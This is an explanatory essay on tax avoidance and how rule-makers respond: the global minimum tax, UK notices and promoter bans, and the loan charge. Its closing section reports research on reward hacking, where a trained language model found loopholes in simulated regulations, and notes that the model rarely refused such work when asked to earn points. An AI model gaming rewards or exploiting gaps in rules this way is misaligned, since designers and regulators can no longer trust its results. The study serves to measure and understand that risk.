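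Drug companies have gone further and shifted abroad the profits they make on sales to American patients. Most large American drug companies earn most of their revenue at home, yet Merck reported a $5 billion loss in the United States and a $26 billion profit abroad. Boller and colleagues found that low foreign taxes explained 78 percent of the gap between the full American tax rate and the rate drug companies paid in 2021–23, compared with 44 percent for technology companies.

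Closing the Double Irish raised the tax on some profits from almost nothing to a moderate rate. But the 2017 American act had already raised the tax on many of those profits while they were still in Bermuda, so the closure mainly changed which government collected the money.

Profit shifting does not seem to have declined worldwide. Samarakoon cites an estimate by Tørsløv and colleagues that companies shifted between $616 billion and $646 billion to low-tax countries in 2015. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, put the figure for 2022 at about $1 trillion, or 35 percent of the profits that multinationals booked outside their home countries. Such estimates count Ireland as a low-tax country, so moving a patent from Bermuda to Dublin does not reduce them. The estimates are also uncertain. Those for the profit that left the United States in 2012 range from $33 billion to $370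 billion or more, partly because company data can count the same profit twice when one foreign subsidiary pays a dividend to another.

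## The global minimum tax

After Ireland closed the Double Irish, a multinational could still look for another low-tax country and another way to move profit there. In October 2021 more than 135 countries and territories agreed to a minimum tax that applies however a group organises its patents, loans and subsidiaries. If the group's effective tax rate in a country falls below 15 percent, some government collects the shortfall. The first countries began applying the tax in 2024.

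### The calculation

The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2021) contains the model rules, which each participating country writes into its own law. The rules cover multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million in two of the previous four years. Governments, charities, pension funds and some investment funds are exempt.

A group works out its effective rate for each country separately, by dividing its tax there by its profit there. If the rate is below 15 percent, the top-up tax is

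(15% − effective rate) × (profit − allowance).

The allowance is a percentage of the group's payroll in the country plus a percentage of the book value of its tangible assets there, such as factories. Both percentages fall gradually to 5 percent by 2033.

Suppose a subsidiary earns a profit of 100, pays tax of 5 and has an allowance of 20. Its effective rate is 5 percent, which is 10 points below the 15 percent minimum. The top-up applies only to the 80 of profit not covered by the allowance, so it is 10 percent of 80, or 8. The subsidiary's total tax is therefore 13 instead of 15.

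The country where the subsidiary operates has the first claim to the 8 in top-up tax, if it has adopted a domestic top-up tax. Otherwise, the parent company's country collects the 8 under the income inclusion rule. If that country has no such rule, other countries where the group operates can share the 8 under the undertaxed profits rule, in proportion to the group's staff and tangible assets in each. If a low-tax country chooses not to collect the tax, the company therefore usually pays the same amount to another country.

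### Why the scheme no longer matters

Officials can apply this formula without knowing how a group lowered its tax. A subsidiary with no staff that collects €60 million of untaxed royalties owes a top-up of €9 million, whether the money came through the Netherlands, Malta or a new route. The group's business purpose does not affect the amount either.

In the model of substitution, the minimum tax works much like a rate cut. Moving 100 of profit from a country with a 25 percent rate to one with no tax used to save 25. With the top-up, it saves 10 if the subsidiary has no allowance, so schemes that cost between 10 and 25 are no longer worthwhile. Unlike the American rate cut of 1986, the minimum tax does not reduce revenue from companies that never avoided tax.

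Schemes that cost less than 10 are still profitable, so some profit shifting should continue. The OECD (2026) estimates that the tax will eventually reduce profit shifting by 22.6 to 44.6 percent, compared with if no country had adopted it.

### What the calculation still depends on

The formula still relies on proxies, such as profit taken from the group's financial accounts with some adjustments. Companies are reluctant to show investors a lower profit, which discourages them from understating the group's total. But investors may not notice when a group moves profit from one subsidiary to another, so tax authorities still have to check the prices subsidiaries charge each other.

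The calculation also allows some deferral. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), a package of changes to the model rules, explains that it adjusts for timing differences, such as those created by writing off a machine immediately, so they do not trigger a top-up tax.

The allowance rewards real activity only slightly. At 5 percent, an extra €1 million of payroll in a country with no other profit tax lowers the top-up by €7,500. A group with €100 million of royalty profit there would need a payroll of €2 billion to avoid the top-up through wages alone. Manufacturers, with many workers and expensive factories, can exempt much more of their profit.

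The allowance and the size threshold exempt a lot of lightly taxed profit. Bachas (2024) studied countries whose official tax rates all exceeded 15 percent and found that over a quarter of the top firms paid less than that. If firms did not change their behaviour, a plain 15 percent domestic minimum tax on the largest 1 percent of firms would increase corporate tax revenue by an average of 14 percent. The global minimum tax would increase it by only a quarter as much.

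A group could fall below the threshold by splitting up, but its owners would have to give up common control. The threshold matters more to governments, which can tax small and large companies at different rates. *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) uses an economic model to predict that tax havens will set different rates under a 15 percent minimum, and notes that Ireland and Switzerland already have.

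### Credits that count as income

Governments have had the most room to soften the minimum through the definition of a tax. Suppose the subsidiary owes tax of 15 on its profit of 100, again with an allowance of 20, and the government gives it a credit of 8 for research. An ordinary credit reduces its tax to 7 and its effective rate to 7 percent. The top-up is then 8 percent of 80, or 6.4, so the subsidiary keeps only 1.6 of the credit.

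The result changes if the government must pay any unused part of the credit in cash within four years. Such a qualified refundable credit resembles a grant, and the rules count it as income. The subsidiary's tax stays at 15 while its income rises to 108, so its effective rate is 13.9 percent. The top-up is about 1.1 percent of 88, or roughly 1, and the subsidiary keeps 7 of the 8.

A refundable credit can occasionally expose a company to top-up tax it would not otherwise owe. OECD Pillars' *When is a qualifying refundable tax credit not beneficial* gives the example of a company whose allowance is large enough to cover its whole profit. The company owes no top-up tax without the credit, but the credit can add income that the allowance does not cover.

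In January 2026 the participating countries also softened the treatment of ordinary credits. The OECD package lets a group count a credit as tax paid if the credit is based on the group's spending or the quantity of physical goods it produces. The amount is capped at 5.5 percent of the greater of the group's payroll in the country and the yearly depreciation of its tangible assets there. The group can instead choose a cap of 1 percent of those assets' book value. If the subsidiary's payroll is 200, its cap is at least 11, so the whole credit of 8 qualifies.

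| Form of the credit | Income counted | Tax counted | Effective rate | Top-up | Net payment to governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0 | 15 |
| Ordinary | 100 | 7 | 7% | 6.4 | 13.4 |
| Qualified refundable | 108 | 15 | 13.9% | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Ordinary, under the 2026 change | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0 | 7 |

In a more extreme example from the OECD, a group earns 1,000 in one year and 500 in the next, in a country with a 15 percent tax. The country gives the group an extra deduction of 1,500 for its spending, which eliminates its tax for both years. The group would have owed top-up taxes totalling 225 under the earlier rules, but under the new rule its official effective rate is 15 percent in both years and it pays nothing.

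The package has some safeguards. The incentive must also be available to companies outside the minimum tax, and its value cannot exceed the spending that earns it. It cannot depend on profits or the value of sales. The OECD concedes that a country could still design an incentive that "formally meets the definition" but mainly serves to offset the minimum tax. It plans to monitor incentives and disqualify any it finds to be of this kind, which amounts to a purpose test for governments.

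### How governments responded

*Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026) covers 223 tax systems and has adoption data for 218. By 2026, 62 had a domestic top-up tax, 47 had the parent-country rule and 33 had the backstop. Another 155, including China and India, had none of the three.

The domestic tax is popular because it lets a country collect money that would otherwise go to another country. Koch and colleagues found that countries were more likely to adopt it when more of the countries their main foreign investors came from had the parent-country rule. Of the 22 places they classify as tax havens, 14 had adopted the domestic tax.

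These countries could adopt the domestic tax without raising their ordinary rates. Ireland kept its rate of 12.5 percent, Bulgaria and Qatar 10 percent, and Hungary 9 percent. The subsidiary with a profit of 100 and an allowance of 20 would pay 15 in a country with a 15 percent corporate tax, but only 12 (15 percent of 80) in a country with only a domestic top-up tax. The second country is cheaper for large investors and can leave small companies untaxed. Bermuda's 15 percent corporate tax, introduced in 2025, applies only to groups above the €750 million threshold.

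Several countries also redesigned their subsidies. Koch and colleagues list Singapore, Ireland, Belgium and the Netherlands among those that introduced or changed credits so that they would count as income. Bermuda passed a law on tax credits in the same year as its new corporate tax. One of the credits is aimed mainly at multinational insurers and is linked to their staff and spending. Governments were now looking for the closest strategy that the rules still allowed, because a country that wants investment has as much reason to look for gaps in the rules as the investor does.

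Competition through tax credits for wages or research is probably less harmful than competition through low tax rates. A company can benefit from a low rate by reporting profit in a country where it has only an office, but it must spend money on wages or research to get the credits. Koch and colleagues conclude that the minimum tax restricts paper profit shifting much more than it restricts competition for real investment, which may even intensify.

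Poorer countries are at a disadvantage in that competition. Many have attracted investors with tax holidays, which require no cash but leave profits subject to a top-up tax. In its *FAQs on Model GloBE Rules*, the OECD expects the minimum tax to reduce the pressure on governments to offer "wasteful tax incentives and tax holidays". But refundable credits require cash, and a poor country may be unable to match those of Singapore or Ireland.

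There is less evidence on what individual companies have done. *Corporates Can Find Ways to Maneuver Around Global Minimum Tax* (Bloomberg Tax, April 2026) reported that companies were complying but also restructuring, and that some were sidestepping the spirit of the tax.

### The exemption for American groups

The United States has not adopted the minimum tax, but the backstop could have let other countries collect top-ups from American groups. The Trump administration negotiated an exemption, which 147 countries and territories accepted in the package of January 5, 2026. Starting that year, groups with an American parent can opt out of both the parent-country rule and the backstop. They still owe domestic top-up taxes in countries that charge them.

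The package does not name the United States in its conditions. It exempts groups whose home country meets several tests:

- Its corporate tax rate is at least 20 percent, including local taxes.
- It has a minimum tax of at least 15 percent that covers a substantial share of large groups' domestic profits.
- It taxes the foreign profits of its companies, even if they have not brought the money home.
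- There is no material risk that its groups will pay less than 15 percent overall, either on their domestic profits or on their foreign profits.
- It gives credit for other countries' domestic top-up taxes.

The OECD tests overall rates for all of a country's groups together and over time, so an individual group can pay less than 15 percent.

The main difference from the global rules is that the United States still pools its companies' foreign profits, as it did under GILTI. Suppose an American group earns 100 untaxed in the Cayman Islands and 100 in Japan, where it pays 30 in tax. Leaving aside any allowance, the global rules would add a top-up tax of 15 on the Cayman profit. Since 2026 the American tax has had a rate of 12.6 percent and allowed a credit for 90 percent of foreign tax. The tax on the pooled profit of 200 is therefore 25.2, and the credit for the Japanese tax is 27, so the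 group owes nothing more.

The exemption therefore matters most in places without a domestic top-up tax. The Cayman Islands, which had no such tax as of 2026, held about 6 percent of American direct investment abroad between 2020 and 2024.

The exemption for American groups also weakens havens' reason to adopt or keep a domestic top-up tax. When other countries would have taxed an American group's profits anyway, a haven that left them untaxed gave up revenue without lowering the group's tax bill. Now it can save the group money. The package tries to prevent this by requiring countries to apply their domestic taxes equally to American and other groups. A haven that exempts only American groups risks losing recognition of its tax, and other countries could then collect top-ups on European groups' profits there. A haven that depends mainly on American business might still find it worthwhile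 to repeal the tax for everyone.

Secretary-General Mathias Cormann called the agreement "a landmark decision in international tax co-operation" in the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*. Supporters argue that it preserves domestic top-up taxes and gives companies more certainty. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* describes it as primarily a response to American concerns. Koch and colleagues warn that European groups may face a heavier burden than their American competitors, and that other large economies may seek the same treatment. Brazil has already approached the OECD about it.

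The countries have promised to review the arrangement by 2029. They will check whether groups have moved their headquarters to exempt countries, and whether profits have grown in low-tax places without a domestic top-up tax.

### First results

In July 2026 the OECD published its first study of how companies had responded, *MNE responses to the global minimum tax*. It compared groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it, before and after the tax began. Michel (2026) reports in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* that the study estimated a 1.7 percentage point increase in effective rates. The study found no statistically significant fall in investment or employment.

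The OECD used this increase to estimate that the tax raised between €79 billion and €109 billion in its first year, or 2.4 to 3.4 percent of the world's corporate tax revenue, as Thomas reported for Reuters. The estimate is a projection from company accounts, not a count of payments. It also depends on how well the response of groups near the threshold predicts that of much larger groups, which have more elaborate tax planning and more to lose from a top-up.

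The OECD had earlier projected $155 billion to $192 billion a year. Michel, who directs tax policy studies at the libertarian Cato Institute, finds that the tax raised about a third of the amount in a still higher forecast from 2023. He blames outdated data on profit shifting and the assumption that nearly every country would take part. Part of the shortfall may be temporary, since companies could use transitional exemptions in 2024. But the OECD's 2026 long-run forecast, which accounts for the American exemption, is still only 3.2 to 5.4 percent of corporate tax revenue.

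Michel also expects investment to fall by about 8 percent, based on other research into how companies respond to tax. That may be too high for this tax, because the allowance exempts part of the return on physical investment. But he is right that a single year is too short to rule out a decline, and the allowance will shrink.

His defence of the American exemption is weaker. The estimated effect on tax rates grew when the OECD removed American groups from its sample, and he infers from this that exempting them has not materially weakened the tax. But the data come from 2024, before the exemption existed, so they cannot show where American groups will book their profits now that they know they are exempt. The OECD also thinks the transitional rules partly explain the result.

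By late 2026 several low-tax countries expected large revenues from the tax. Ireland forecast €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year over the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expected windfalls, and Guernsey's treasury lead said that fewer than 10 percent of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax (Speck, *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, 2026).

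The model in *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* predicted that havens would lose from the reform. They have instead received windfalls, which show that many groups still find it worthwhile to book profits there at 15 percent. The windfalls do not yet refute the prediction, since companies may take several years to move. Nor do they show that the tax has failed, because the rules give the country where the profit is booked the first claim on a top-up.

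## British measures against scheme users and promoters

The British Parliament had usually responded to a tax avoidance scheme by rewriting the rule it exploited. In 2014 it also adopted measures that, like the global minimum tax on multinationals, did not depend on how a particular scheme lowered tax. They made schemes sold to individuals and smaller businesses less rewarding to use while HMRC was disputing them. HMRC's *Follower notices and accelerated payments* calls this "changing the economics of avoidance".

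Scheme users had a financial advantage because disputes took years and they usually kept the disputed tax in the meantime. When a scheme had many users, HMRC took a few representative cases to court. If it won, some of the other users still refused to pay. They argued that small differences in their arrangements made the ruling irrelevant to them, and HMRC had to litigate again.

### Paying before the ruling

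An accelerated payment notice requires a user to pay the disputed tax before a court decides whether her scheme works. HMRC can send one if it is already challenging her tax return and one of three conditions holds: the scheme falls under the DOTAS disclosure rules, HMRC is acting against it under the general anti-abuse rule, or she has received a follower notice. If she later wins, HMRC repays the money with interest.

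The general anti-abuse rule of 2013 lets HMRC cancel a tax advantage if using the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". HMRC must first ask an independent panel for its opinion, which takes time but gives taxpayers some protection. Since 2016, users who lose under the rule have also faced a penalty of 60 percent of the tax. Because the rule doesn't depend on disclosure, HMRC can use it to demand early payment for schemes that promoters kept secret.

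HMRC can send a follower notice after it has won a final ruling in another taxpayer's case, if the reasoning would also defeat the recipient's scheme. The recipient then has 90 days to give up the tax advantage or risk a penalty of up to 50 percent of the disputed tax. The ruling can come from the lowest tribunal if nobody appeals, even though its rulings don't bind other tribunals.

HMRC gives the example of a scheme that fails because its user was not really trading. The 25 other people who used the same scheme could all expect notices. Another 30 people, whose scheme differed only in the asset they supposedly traded, very probably could too. HMRC is much less certain about 20 others, whose scheme had different financing and exposed them to more risk. A promoter therefore gains little by changing the asset, and adding real risk may help but requires the clients to bear that risk.

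### One user's cash position

Suppose a consultant uses a scheme to avoid £100,000 of tax, and the dispute lasts six years. She can earn 6 percent a year after tax on the money. HMRC charges 3 percent simple interest on late tax and pays 0.5 percent on tax it refunds. The table shows how much better or worse off she is after six years than if she had never used the scheme, excluding the promoter's fee and legal costs. It assumes that she receives any notices at the start, refuses to concede, and owes the follower penalty, at the full 50 percent, only if she loses.

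| | She loses | She wins |
|---|---|---|
| No notices | +£23,900 | +£141,900 |
| Accelerated payment notice | £0 | +£103,000 |
| Both notices | −£50,000 | +£103,000 |

Without the notices, she gains even from a scheme that fails, because she has in effect borrowed £100,000 from the government at 3 percent. She could have paid the promoter almost £17,000 at the start and still made a profit. The accelerated payment removes that gain. With both notices, continuing the dispute is worthwhile only if her chance of winning is above about one in three.

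### Money collected and court challenges

HMRC had forecast that accelerated payment notices would bring in £210 million by March 2015, but it received £596 million, of which it refunded £28 million after legal challenges, according to Accountancy Age's *10,000 accelerated payment notices issued by HMRC* (2015). HMRC's *£3 billion collected from users of tax avoidance schemes* (2016) reports that the total passed £3 billion in September 2016. By July 2017 it was over £4 billion from more than 75,000 notices, or roughly £53,000 each, according to CIPP's *Payment policy nets more than £4bn from tax avoiders* (2017).

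These totals overstate the extra revenue. HMRC would eventually have collected some of the tax anyway, and it has to return the money to users who win. Tax Journal's *HMRC raises £1bn accelerated payments* (2015) reported that the government described the programme as "bringing forward" £5.5 billion by March 2020. Much of the money also came from old disputes, because the notices covered schemes that people had joined before 2014.

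The main objection was that people had to pay before a tribunal had heard their case. Those who had already spent the money might have to borrow or sell their homes to pay tax they did not owe. They cannot appeal to a tribunal against either notice, but they can ask HMRC to reconsider or ask the High Court to review whether HMRC acted lawfully. Pinsent Masons' *HMRC reports 'record' £1bn tax take from use of accelerated payment notices* describes a High Court challenge that the firm brought for members of limited liability partnerships, lost, and then appealed. By July 2017 HMRC had won all six judicial reviews of the accelerated payment rules.

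Follower notices proved easier to challenge. In *Haworth* (2021), the Supreme Court cancelled one because HMRC had issued it believing only that an earlier ruling was likely to defeat the taxpayer's scheme. HMRC must now believe that no reasonable person could dispute that the ruling would do so. This answers part of the fairness objection, but a taxpayer can still face a penalty because another taxpayer argued a similar case badly and did not appeal.

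### From wealthy clients to agency workers

The notices worked best against people who knew they were taking a risk by using a scheme, but promoters increasingly sold to people who did not know this. Tax Journal's *Avoidance schemes on the rise* reports that earlier schemes had often attracted wealthy clients, but that by 2018–19 the market had shifted towards middle-income contractors and agency workers. During the pandemic, promoters targeted health workers who had returned to the National Health Service. They also offered people who owed tax on failed schemes another scheme as a way out.

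By 2020–21, disguised remuneration made up about 99 percent of the market. Most of these schemes ran through umbrella companies, which employ agency workers on paper and handle their payroll. Many do this properly, but a dishonest one might receive £1,000 from an agency for a nurse's week of work, pay her £250 as wages and £600 as a "loan", and keep £150. She owes almost no tax on the wages, so she takes home nearly £850, much more than if the company had paid it all as wages.

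HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2020 to 2021)* (2022) attributes most schemes to 20 to 30 promoter organisations. These promoters worked through some 70 to 80 umbrella companies. Many of the companies closed within two or three years, and new ones then started selling new schemes. About 31,000 individuals used a scheme in 2020–21, compared with 26,000 in 2014–15, while the number of employers fell from 4,000 to 1,000. The rise among individuals may not be real, because HMRC became better at identifying users over that period.

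LITRG, which campaigns on tax for people with low incomes, argued in 2025 that many workers do not know they are in a scheme. Umbrella companies use these schemes to cut their own costs, and may pass some of the saving to the agencies and businesses that hire the workers. In the model of substitution, the company chooses the strategy and the worker bears much of the cost if it fails, so threatening the worker with an early tax bill cannot deter that choice.

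### How much tax the schemes cost

HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2019 to 2020)* put the loss from marketed schemes at £0.5 billion in both 2018–19 and 2019–20. HMRC's estimate for 2020–21 was £0.4 billion. Its 2025 estimate for 2023–24 was £0.2 billion, but HMRC had changed its method by then, which may explain part of the apparent fall.

Critics have long considered such figures too low. Tax Research UK's *I would love the UK to have reliable tax gap data* (2017) disputed an estimate of £1 billion for all avoidance of income tax, national insurance (Britain's social security contributions) and capital gains tax. It pointed out that the government attributed at least £500 million of lost national insurance alone to people who had set up companies to save tax. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since HMRC may regard setting up a company as a choice Parliament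 allows.

HMRC's *1. Tax gaps* (2026) gives a longer series that covers unpaid tax of every kind. The gap for income tax, national insurance and capital gains tax rose from 4.5 percent of the tax due in 2005–06 to 5.3 percent in 2013–14, then fell to 4.0 percent in 2024–25. The timing fits the 2014 measures, but marketed avoidance is too small to explain much of the fall. The gap for these taxes was about £21 billion in 2024–25, roughly a hundred times the latest estimate for marketed avoidance.

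### The loan charge

Disguised remuneration had also left HMRC with many old cases. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled against a scheme used by Rangers, the Scottish football club, but HMRC had never opened enquiries into many earlier users of such schemes. That year Parliament enacted the loan charge, which applied even to those users. The charge added together all the disguised loans a person still had outstanding on April 5, 2019 and taxed the total as income for a single year, 2018–19.

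Adding the loans together could greatly increase the tax. Suppose a care worker in England had £20,000 of ordinary income every year and received another £20,000 a year in loans from 2013–14 to 2017–18. If HMRC had taxed each loan when she received it, she would have owed 20 percent income tax on it, or £20,000 in all. The loan charge instead added all £100,000 to her 2018–19 income, bringing it to £120,000. That put most of the loans into the 40 percent band and took away most of her tax-free allowance, so she owed about £38,700 on them.

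The government softened the charge after a review in 2019, but thousands of people still did not settle. A second review, by the tax adviser Ray McCann in 2025, found that hostility towards the policy and HMRC's handling of it had discouraged them from settling. The minister responsible acknowledged in HM Treasury's *Government response to the Loan Charge Review 2025* (2025) that some users had not been properly informed of the risks, and described the "struggle and anxiety" they had told him about. He maintained that they had received income without paying the proper tax on it.

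The government accepted McCann's nine recommendations except for part of one, which would have written off whatever a person could not pay within ten years. Under the new terms, HMRC calculates the tax for the years in which people received the loans, drops late payment interest and penalties, and makes an allowance of up to 10 percent of the scheme income for promoters' fees. The government also took a further £5,000 off everyone's bill and capped the total reduction at £70,000. If the care worker gets the full allowance for fees, her bill falls from £38,700 to £5,000.

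HMRC had opened the settlement scheme by September 2026, according to 4ni's *HMRC Launches Loan Charge Settlement Scheme Offering Major Bill Reductions* (2026). HMRC expects most participants to save at least half and about a third to owe nothing. People who refuse to settle will owe the full charge.

The new terms correct the most obvious unfairness only for people who had not already settled and paid. Someone in the care worker's position who paid promptly may have paid several times as much as someone who held out, even though follower notices were meant to encourage users to settle promptly.

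### Measures against sellers

Parliament has also given HMRC a growing set of powers over the people who sell schemes or help to sell them.

| Year | New power |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Monitor promoters with a bad record and order them to change their conduct |
| 2017 | Penalise "enablers", such as advisers who help design or sell a scheme that later fails |
| 2021 | Order a promoter to stop selling a particular scheme |
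| 2022 | Name promoters and their directors sooner, ask courts to close companies or freeze assets, and penalise British firms that help foreign promoters |
| 2024 | Prosecute promoters who ignore a stop notice, and disqualify their directors more quickly |

HMRC was slow to use some of these powers. By September 2022 it had sent over 230 notices demanding information from promoters and suspected enablers, but it was still preparing its first enabler penalties, five years after Parliament had authorised them. One reason for the delay is that HMRC can charge these penalties only after defeating the scheme.

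A stop notice works sooner, requiring the promoter to stop selling the scheme, tell its clients about the notice and give HMRC the names of users. Ignoring the notice can lead to a penalty of over £1 million and has also been a crime since February 2024. RPC's *Will the UK government's latest measures targeting promoters of tax avoidance* notes that this is a strict liability offence, so prosecutors need not prove that the promoter intended to break the law.

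According to HMRC's annual report for 2025–26, penalties for breaching stop notices have totalled about £42 million since 2021. HMRC issued 8 stop notices that year, down from 40, which it attributes largely to having used other powers to stop schemes earlier. It published the names of 69 schemes and 68 promoters, compared with 20 schemes and 18 promoters by September 2022. These figures don't show how many workers left a scheme or how much of the £42 million promoters paid.

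Promoters may not have paid all of their penalties. TaxWatch's *Is HMRC fighting the right fight on avoidance schemes?* (2024) considered a £1 million penalty against one promoter unlikely to be collected, and found no evidence of criminal prosecutions of promoters in the previous five years. HMRC had reported more than 20 convictions since April 2016 over arrangements marketed as tax avoidance. Both statements could be true, since some of the convictions may date from before 2019 or concern people other than promoters.

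Promoters could also escape a stop notice by closing one company and selling the same scheme through another, a practice known as "phoenixing". The Chartered Institute of Taxation (CIOT), a professional body, recognised this problem in Tax Adviser's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance*.

### The Finance Act 2026

The 2026 act therefore bans some schemes regardless of who sells them. HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance schemes* (2025) describes the main powers as the government proposed them:

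- Nobody may promote an avoidance arrangement that has no realistic prospect of success.
- HMRC can describe other arrangements in regulations that forbid everyone to promote them. Breaking either ban can lead to a fine or prosecution.
- If a promoter breaks these regulations or a stop notice, HMRC can order banks, insurers and social media companies to stop supplying services it uses to promote avoidance. The orders cannot cover legal advice, audits or internet access.
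- HMRC can demand documents from people it suspects of being connected to a scheme, and can obtain promoters' bank records with a tribunal's approval.
- HMRC can impose penalties for failing to disclose a scheme without first going to a tribunal.

The bans close the gap that phoenixing exploited, but the regulations still depend on describing a scheme, so a promoter may try to sell a variant that the description doesn't cover. The ban on hopeless schemes needs no description, but its weakness is that somebody has to judge a scheme's prospects, and the seller faces prosecution if that judgement goes against him.

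Professional bodies focused on this risk while the bill was before Parliament. In Tax Adviser's *Finance Bill 2025-26* (2026), the CIOT said the government had not consulted adequately on the ban and asked for a reasonable excuse defence. It worried that the bill also covered arrangements "likely to be marketed", which could include ordinary advice. The Association of Taxation Technicians warned that people might recognise a hopeless argument only with hindsight. In *Finance (No. 2) Bill 2025-26 clauses 156-162*, the chartered accountants' institute, ICAEW, objected that an adviser who overlooked a rule or received wrong information from a client could face prison for an honest mistake.

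These objections are weak for the disguised loans that dominate the market, because the courts have already rejected such schemes. They are stronger where the law is unsettled, and there the new powers are more likely to deter an honest adviser with a licence to lose than a promoter who expects to close his company anyway. The CIOT also doubted how far the powers would reach the remaining promoters, most of whom have some presence abroad. Orders to suppliers may help, because a promoter abroad still needs to advertise to British workers and pay them.

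The government expected the package to have a negligible effect on revenue in every year to 2030–31. The power to impose disclosure penalties directly took effect on March 18, 2026, and HMRC published guidance on it in May, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Issues Guidance on Avoidance Scheme Penalties* (2026). HMRC appears not to have used the new bans or the orders to suppliers by early December.

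A separate change may matter more to agency workers. Since April 2026, a recruitment agency that supplies workers through an umbrella company has shared liability with the company for any payroll tax it fails to pay. If there is no agency, the business that hires the workers is liable. An established agency or hospital cannot easily close and leave its debts behind, as an umbrella company can, and it can choose which umbrella companies to deal with. The change is close to LITRG's recommendation to alter the incentives of the businesses that benefit from cheap labour instead of relying on workers to recognise a scheme.

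## Patching rules against AI systems

Penalties and early tax bills deter people who have money to lose, but they have no direct equivalent for an AI system trained by reinforcement learning. In this training, a model produces many outputs, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The reward function is a proxy for what the designers want. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing what the designers want.

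The patch cycle appeared in AI research more than forty years ago. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval war game. The rules required every fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders, and they swapped places with damaged ships during the battle. The organisers made swapping slower from 1982, but Lenat wrote that the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one, a fleet sank its own damaged ship so that it would not slow the others.

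### A simulation of the cycle

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes SocioHack, which repeats the experiment with a trained language model and 72 simulated rule systems. The researchers built 32 from real regulations on subjects such as drug patents, airline tickets and international tax. They removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those loopholes to invented worlds, so the model cannot rely on what it has read about real institutions.

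Each round has four steps:

1. The model reads the rules, the scoring system and the patches so far, and writes six plans. Nothing in its instructions mentions loopholes.
2. A second AI model, the simulator, works out what actions each plan involves, what would follow from them and how many points the plan earns.
3. A plan that breaks a patch gets no reward. The others get more reward the better they score within the group, and extra for beating the best score so far.
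4. The algorithm adjusts the model, and an AI system writes a patch against each successful exploit.

After ten rounds on each real regulation, the model had rediscovered 61.25 percent of the historical patches. A patch counts as rediscovered if at least one of the model's plans exploited the gap that the patch had closed. On the rules on international profit shifting, the model rediscovered 80 percent. The table compares this training with three methods that generate the same number of plans without changing the model. The figures are percentages of the patches in the answer key.

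| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, with patches | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| All plans at once, no patches | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated prompting, with patches | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |

Training raised the model's score on real regulations by only 7.5 points, and in the invented worlds it did worse than simply asking for 60 plans. Some of the model's success on real regulations may also come from memory. In the drug patent simulation, the model's exploits led to patches in the same order as the real reforms of 2003 and 2013, followed by patches resembling bills that Congress has not passed. A model that had read about those reforms might well produce the same order. But memory does not explain the results in the invented worlds, where the model still found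 about half of the planted gaps.

The model also seems to have learned a general ability to find gaps. The best version trained only on real regulations beat the models trained directly on the planted loopholes by more than 15 points in both realistic and invented settings.

### Penalties and repeated patches

The scoring systems deduct points for bad outcomes, such as the suspension of a user's account. Liu and colleagues multiplied these deductions by factors from zero to 20. Larger deductions delayed the first successful exploit but barely changed the share of historical patches that the model rediscovered, probably because a deduction affects only plans that trigger it. In the model of substitution, a deduction raises c(s) for some strategies, and the search moves to others.

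The researchers extended five of the simulations to 100 rounds.

| Rules | Exploits found | Patches at the end | Training step with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

Exploits kept accumulating through all 100 rounds, but they generally became less profitable. Scores usually peaked early and then fell, and in four of the five simulations the pass rate was zero in the last round. By this measure the patches partly worked, much as successive bans push a taxpayer towards strategies that save her less.

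The lower scores may exaggerate the improvement, because many patches restricted whatever had earned the points but left the underlying mechanism unchanged. If a company earns points by delaying a competitor's product, for example, a cap on the points for each delay lowers the score, but the competitor still has to wait. In the drug patent and credit card simulations, later plans often kept the old mechanism but reworded it to fit the patches. The American farm rule of 1969 had a similar weakness, since it left the early deductions in place.

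An AI system wrote all these patches, so the result does not show how well a skilled human drafter would have done. The model's safeguards were little help. It often refused when the researchers asked it outright to find a loophole, but almost never when they asked it to earn points. When asked to review the exploits it had found, it flagged only 37 percent.

AI systems also did the scoring and decided which exploits matched which historical patches. Human reviewers agreed with 93 of 100 matching decisions and accepted about 90 percent of the simulator's readings of the plans. The model could barely predict which of two plans the simulator would prefer, which suggests that it was exploiting the rules rather than the simulator's quirks. But none of these checks shows that a plan would work in a real institution. The researchers trained only open-weight models, which anyone can download. Four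 models smaller than the main one rediscovered 46 to 52 percent of the historical patches. The strongest commercial models might find more.

### Finding gaps in real tax law

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) used real American tax law instead of a simulation. The researchers reconstructed 36 known strategies, 29 of them from the IRS's list of transactions. Each reconstruction took at least nine hours of expert work. They classified 21 of the strategies as "legal cleverness" with the wording of the law, a category they added to Stiglitz's three principles. This supports the view that drafting itself creates gaps, but it does not show how common those gaps are, because the researchers left out strategies that depend on uncertain valuations, such as inflated conservation easements.

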